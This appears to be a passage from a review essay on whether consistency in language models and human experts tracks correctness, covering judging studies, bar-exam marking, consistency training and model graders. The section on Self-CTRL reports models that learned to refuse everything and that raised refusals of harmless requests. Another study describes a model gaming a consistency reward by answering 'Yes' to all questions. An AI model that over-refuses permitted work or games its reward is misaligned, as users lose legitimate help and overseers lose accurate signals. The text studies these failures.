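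The readings predict different patterns. A judge with a richer idea of justice should depart from the rule more often when it is harsh, and should do the same when a similar case comes back. If a judge is unreliable, the facts of the case shouldn't help anyone predict when she will depart from the rule. The effect of sympathy fits the first reading better, since it is a regular response to a feature of the case, while mistakes of fact in the choice-of-law experiment fit the second. But a regular response isn't necessarily a principle. Leniency towards a more sympathetic defendant is part of a judge's idea of justice if she would defend it. If she would deny that sympathy had played any part, her decisions don't follow the principles she states.

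Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

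The models' formalism was therefore partly a response to instructions. They could reason from either consideration but seldom weighed one against the other. If a judge has one domain model that includes both considerations, changing the instructions should shift the balance between them without eliminating either. Prompting the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions.

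Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Unless the same people decided the same case more than once, this again compares variation within a model with variation between people. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the models lawyers use now may not be as rigid.

### One strict examiner

Comparing different models with different experts avoids this mismatch. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and three models marked the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All six had the official marking rules and a reference answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the models (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.91) and 0.36 for the examiners (−0.09 to 0.71). Both figures are imprecise because there were so few answers.

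Almost all of the gap comes from three answers to one question. In each, the candidate correctly concluded that a supplier could demand payment from a company, but didn't cite the section of the code that determines this. The table shows the marks out of ten.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
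| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

The marking rules give a correct conclusion 0 to 1 marks if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but they don't cover sensible reasoning that omits the decisive section. Without the three answers of this kind, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

Examiner A took the strict view all three times, which Kahneman and his co-authors would call stable pattern noise. The examiners' low alpha of 0.36 doesn't mean that any of them was erratic, because all three could be perfectly consistent over time and still produce it.

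The researchers then extended the panel to 26 models. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them gave average marks in or near the range of examiners B and C, and three gave marks between that range and examiner A's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, but it gave 5.5, 1 and 0.5, so it didn't take the strict view on all three answers. Models can therefore agree closely because they read an unclear rule the same way, even when a qualified examiner reads it differently. The three original models also agreed less when the researchers withheld the reference answer, with alpha falling to 0.47.

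The researchers had each of the three original models mark the answers again with three new random seeds at temperature 0. Alpha between a model's own sets of marks was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. There are no matching figures for the examiners, who marked each answer only once.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the added models, wrote coherent legal analysis of the 15 answers but gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. A marker like that could give very repeatable marks while missing most of the differences between candidates, so agreement statistics should be read alongside the marks themselves.

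### People who repeat and defend their mistakes

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked non-experts the same questions twice. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. In one, a mountain or a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must say whether the object is now north or south of him. Neither turning around nor the choice of object changes the answer.

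The first group of 142 people got 71% of the problems right. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, but many of the 46 models made the same mistakes as people. Both groups did better with distant places such as cities than with nearby objects such as paintings.

To test whether the human errors were lapses of attention, the researchers gave the problems to 70 more people and later repeated the questions those people had got wrong. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.60, and the odds of a wrong second answer were about 3.8 times as high after a wrong first answer. The mistakes were therefore partly stable, though some of the stability may be memory, because the repeats came in the same session. People also wrote justifications for their incorrect answers.

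Unlike most of the others, this study measures within-person variation but not how often a single model changes its answer. For the models, it reports how similar they are to each other.

Changing one noun could greatly change people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of participants answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Studdiford and Lupyan take results like this as a sign that people match a problem to familiar patterns rather than apply an abstract model of heat. But a participant might reasonably assume that someone who turns on a stove near a pot of stew is about to warm it up. As with the judges, answers that depart from the key could be mistakes or could reflect knowledge that the key leaves out.

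In the open models, the researchers identified attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose activity depended on the particular object mentioned, and others whose activity depended on the relation, such as "north of". Switching off the object heads reduced a model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the relation heads. The models represented the abstract relations, but their human-like answers came mainly from the content of the problem. Frontier models resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

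This is weak evidence about practitioners. The physics professor who sorted problems by the law that solves them had learned through training to ignore whether a card mentioned a ramp or a merry-go-round. None of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants were tested in a field where they had comparable training.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave experts and models the same cases and then retested both after a delay, with the cases reworded, and under questioning. VALUEPRISM could add the delayed retest fairly easily, since its survey took physicians about an hour. If the same 25 physicians answered again after several months, researchers would have 1,250 pairs of judgments. A reversal rate of 20% would then have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same physician are related. Researchers could compare that rate directly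 with a model's.

The full experiment would need five parts, with experts and models doing the same thing in each.

| Part | What experts and models do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Judge the same cases again months later, mixed with new ones | How often each one changes its own judgment |
| Rewording | Judge some of the repeated cases as checked paraphrases | Any further change caused by wording |
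| Changed facts | Judge some cases with one decisive fact altered | Sensitivity |
| Questioning | Respond to bare disagreement in some cases and to sound counter-evidence in others | Whether pressure or evidence changes the judgment |
| Reasons | Explain some decisions, and state general principles in a separate session | Whether the reasons predict later judgments |

Some cases should be repeated word for word, as a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. The set should also include cases on which the profession agrees and cases on which it is divided, so that the choice of cases doesn't make experts look more or less consistent than they are.

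Over a six-month delay, experts forget cases and gain experience, but a fixed version of a model does neither. Researchers would therefore need to test the same dated version again to measure the model's own variation. They would also need to test whatever the provider then offers under the same product name, because that is what a returning patient would consult. Experts also can't start each case without any memory of the previous ones, as a model can with an empty context window, so they should see only one version of a case in each session. The questioning should come last so that it doesn't affect their other judgments.

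To test the stated reasons, researchers could use the test of self-explanations described earlier, in which observers predict the next answer with and without the explanation. Observers in those studies predicted models' answers, so the studies don't show how much a physician's explanation would help. Researchers should ask about general principles in a session well apart from the cases, because the philosophers who read trolley problems adjusted their principles to fit the verdicts they had just given.

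The same design would help decide between the two explanations of the judges' behaviour. If a judge favoured the sympathetic party in both sessions, and gave a reason that predicted her ruling in a third case, she would be applying a view of justice missing from the legal rule. If she ruled the other way six months later and explained both rulings with equal confidence, the simpler explanation would be that she is inconsistent.

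## Does making a model more consistent make it more correct?

Nobody knows whether insects are conscious, so nobody can mark a language model's answer to that question right or wrong. A tester can still check whether the model's answers contradict one another. In an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld argues that consistency could therefore be a useful training signal for philosophy and similar subjects. People who disagree about the answers usually agree about which answers have to match. Models can also reword the questions themselves, so the checks require little human work.

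Ordinary training misses contradictions because it mostly scores each answer separately, as *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out. Rewarding consistency would penalise them, but a model can earn the reward without being right. Suppose the man with the swollen calf sends his message in two wordings:

| Message | Correct answer | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
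| Terse version | See someone today | Rest and see |
| Apologetic version | See someone today | Rest and see |

The chatbot scores full marks for consistency but zero for accuracy. If it had answered one message correctly, its consistency score would be lower, and training could raise that score by changing either the correct answer or the wrong one. Whether consistency training makes a model more correct therefore depends on which of two conflicting answers it tends to change.

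### Are consistent models better judges of arguments?

Oesterheld tested for a link using a dataset called LMCA, in which experts have rated critiques of various positions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes what seems to be the same collection, with 951 rated critiques on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Oesterheld produced 398 lightly reworded critiques and had 32 models, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rate both versions. Each model rated each version 20 to 40 times, and its inconsistency was:

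inconsistency = (difference between its average ratings of the two versions)² / variance of its ratings across the dataset

Oesterheld also corrected for the difference that random sampling alone would produce. As in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, dividing by the variance of a model's ratings across the dataset stops the model from scoring well by rating everything the same. If a model's ratings of the two versions differ by 0.1 and its ratings across the dataset have a standard deviation of 0.2, its inconsistency is 0.1² / 0.2², or 0.25. A model whose two ratings differ by only 0.01, but whose ratings across the dataset also have a standard deviation of 0.01, gets a worse score of 1.

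Models whose rankings of the critiques were closer to the experts' were somewhat more consistent, with a correlation of 0.38. That figure excludes a Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as any other. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. As with the forecasting models, general ability could explain both the agreement with experts and the consistency.

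A second test resembles training more closely because it kept the model fixed. Oesterheld tested GPT-5 Nano with 116 random combinations of instructions, examples and temperature. Combinations that made the model more consistent also tended to make it a better judge, but the correlation was only 0.24, so consistency accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well it judged. The true link may be stronger, since both measurements were noisy. With Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03, and Anthropic retired the model before Oesterheld could collect more data.

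A model can also lower its inconsistency score by giving many ratings of 0 and 1, which increases the variance of its ratings but doesn't make it more discerning.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The failure in the calf example has happened in practice. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to give matching answers to paraphrased questions about medical images. The model learned to say "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers fixed this by also penalising wrong answers:

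total penalty = inconsistency + λ × error

The weight λ sets how much accuracy counts. The fix works, but it requires known correct answers, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another method has the model answer each question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this helped only models that already specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, but after 500 training steps its performance collapsed as it converged on a single output. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case in which Qwen2.5-7B's answers became increasingly consistent without a matching gain in accuracy.

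Rewarding agreement can still teach a model something. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained one copy of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority answers and another on the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after 20 training steps.

| Training | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
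| None | – | 74.7% |
| Own majority answers | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Correct answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Training the model on its own majority answers mostly taught it to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. But the training also corrected some majority answers. On the hardest problems, none of which the model was trained on, 13 of the 66 majority answers that were initially wrong became right, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

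Wilson and colleagues explain this by how errors combine. Each training step averages the updates from many questions. If the wrong answers are wrong in unrelated ways, their effects largely cancel out, while the right answers reinforce one another. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Reversing about 20% of the marks at random didn't change the expected direction of training. But when they reversed the same share using a rule based on answer length, the similarity to the direction of correct training fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction.

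The researchers therefore expect the method to fail on widely shared misconceptions. A chatbot that wrongly ruled out clots in young people would make the same mistake about every young patient, and its votes would reinforce that mistake.

Some methods go beyond repeated answers and look for a set of labels that are consistent with each other. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a collection of questions and an algorithm resolves any contradictions. The model then trains on some of the labels, relabels the rest and repeats the process. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that such methods have worked as well as training on correct labels. The correctness has to come from what the model has already learned, so these methods are most promising where it knows the subject but doesn't use that knowledge reliably.

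### Teaching a model to recognise a paraphrase

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to restate a question, write their own paraphrase of it, and check that they would choose the same option for both. The dataset has three wordings of each multiple-choice question, with the options in eight orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with the options in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three.

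Choi measured how much a model's accuracy on a question varied across the three wordings. The table shows this variation as an average standard deviation in percentage points, converted back from the published scores, so lower figures mean more consistency.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before → after | Variation before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
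| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency and accuracy rose together in four of the six rows. In mathematics, however, Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent. Before training, Mistral varied much less than Llama on the mathematics questions even though it got only about a third of them right, which is possible because a model that is wrong under every wording shows no variation.

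Llama's improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Choi chose questions that Llama had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent on them.

### Changing the description or changing the conduct

A model can also contradict its own account of how it behaves. Suppose a chatbot's stated rule is to send everyone with one swollen calf to a doctor, but it tells patients to rest if they write apologetically. Training could resolve the contradiction by changing the description to disclose that apologetic patients get less cautious advice, or by changing the conduct so that the chatbot sends them to a doctor too.

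Both changes would make the chatbot consistent. The first would give users an accurate warning about a bad habit without improving the medical advice. The second would improve the advice only if the stated rule is good. If that rule were to send home anyone under 40, making the chatbot follow it would spread the mistake to more patients.

*Self-CTRL* uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its behaviour and its responses match. The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately responds to a request of that type. A panel of AI judges scores whether the response fits the description. Training can then update the descriptions, the responses or both.

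Updating the descriptions made them far more informative. The normalised gain from showing them to an observer rose from −0.09 to 0.81. When another model used the descriptions to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36%.

Updating the responses made the model safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the model also refused 10% of harmless requests from ordinary conversations, up from about 1%, and its descriptions still misled the observer, with a normalised gain of −0.29. Following the stated rule may not have been essential, since a version trained by a judge that was not given the rule did slightly better on the test with newly written requests.

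Without safeguards, training often produced models that were consistent only in trivial ways. Some claimed to refuse everything and did so, while others adopted the rule "be safe", which fits almost any response. The researchers therefore penalised needless refusals and used judges with conflicting ethical views, who tend to disagree about whether a response follows a vague rule. The training requests also had to include some that the model would refuse. Qwen3-8B refused so few that its responses gave little evidence of where its rule applied.

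### Do trained explanations keep up with later changes?

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that when further training changes a model's behaviour, its explanations of that behaviour can change too. Otherwise, a model that had learned to describe itself accurately could become inaccurate. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed part of a prompt, such as a hint. They took the correct predictions from the model's behaviour before this training, and penalised it for drifting from that behaviour.

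The model's behaviour drifted a little despite the penalty for drifting. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals, although it had never been given a correct explanation of the new behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

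In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour and disappeared at 60%. The effect also appeared with explanations from Llama 3.1 8B, which matched Qwen's only 53% of the time, so 70% isn't a general minimum.

Qwen could also explain new behaviour. The researchers taught it to answer nonsense questions but not to explain its answers, and its explanations were right 90.5% of the time. A copy that hadn't learned the nonsense answers could predict them only at chance. These results suggest that some of what such training teaches depends on the model's own workings, though the researchers trained and tested each model on only one narrow kind of explanation. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues' experiments had suggested that such training teaches facts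 about a model rather than introspection.

Even if a model's explanations of its behaviour stay accurate as that behaviour changes, their accuracy can't show whether the behaviour has improved. If further training made a chatbot more eager to please, an accurate self-explanation would describe that change.

### Learning to fail the same way

The clearest example of errors becoming more consistent comes from *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University. The researchers changed the numbers in school mathematics problems but kept the solution method the same. Models answered by writing short programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on correct programs.

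After training, Llama's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.2% on the original problems and from 69.2% to 74.6% on the altered ones. The gap between the two sets barely changed, from 14.4 points to 13.7. The researchers call this result "consistency without correctness", but that description is too strong, since Llama became about five points more accurate on both sets.

However, its remaining mistakes became more uniform. By the published figures, Llama got about 184 of the 1,121 original problems wrong before training, but it solved at least one altered version of 167 of them. After training, it got 132 wrong and solved at least one altered version of only 87 of those. The number of problems it failed in every version therefore rose from about 17 to 45.

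Those counts ignore rounding mistakes. By the same scoring, the gap between original and altered problems narrowed from 7.6 points to 5.2. Part of any gap comes from the answer key, which was wrong for about 8% of the altered problems. But the gains didn't carry over to a harder set of problems, or to answers written as ordinary reasoning instead of programs, so the models don't seem to have learned a more general method.

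Consistent errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones, while a large model makes 5 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones. Repeating each question would expose three-quarters of the small model's errors, but only a third of the large model's.

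The same consistency score can also mean different things in models of different sizes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that among models with up to 15 billion weights, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79).

### Graders that repeat themselves

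Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, and they often check these graders by running them twice. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders in March and April 2026. Each grader chose the better of two answers. They measured *test-retest reliability*, or how well a grader's verdicts agree when it sees the same pairs again. They also swapped the order of the answers to measure *position bias*, or how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%.

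| Grader | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Agreement with the correct answer (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

The first two columns of figures come from MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and the last from JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader in the study and one of the least accurate. A position bias of 0.192 means that answers in the favoured position won about 69% of the time. Because the order was swapped, each position should have won half the time. Repeating the test in the same order can't reveal this bias, because the grader makes the same mistake each time.

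Strong graders can be both consistent and accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.004 and a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 did worse, with a position bias of 0.083 and a kappa of 0.606, though the researchers had turned off its written reasoning.

On MT-Bench, the graders matched human preferences 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first, second or tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages exclude pairs that people called ties, while the kappas seem to include them, so the graders probably also had trouble recognising ties.

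Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an even wider gap between consistency and correctness in two small models that scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B repeated the same score for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average scores of nine people. Disagreement among the people can't explain these low correlations, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

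### What a consistency score needs beside it

Three other checks can catch most of these failures, though each has a blind spot.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Answers that are consistently wrong | Errors outside the questions it covers |
| Reversed cases | Answers that stay the same whatever the facts or the order | A rule that responds to the facts in the wrong direction |
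| New cases | Consistency limited to the questions or format used in training | A misconception that applies to new cases too |

Answer keys also need checking, since the one in the Pennsylvania study was faulty. Reversed cases can change a decisive fact, such as whether one calf is swollen or both, or just the order of two essays. New cases matter most when a model was trained to be consistent, because it may have learned to pass the particular check used in training. They should vary in format as well as in facts.

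Moral questions need one more precaution, because a tester who assumes that two moral cases are equivalent could train a model to ignore a difference that matters. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* that a model may depart from consistency when it has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason clear.

When a field has no complete answer key, testers can include some questions from it that have settled answers. For example, nobody can grade a model's answer on whether insects are conscious, but a philosopher can check whether the model identifies a contradiction in an argument on the subject. If it misses such mistakes, its consistent answer about insects deserves little weight.
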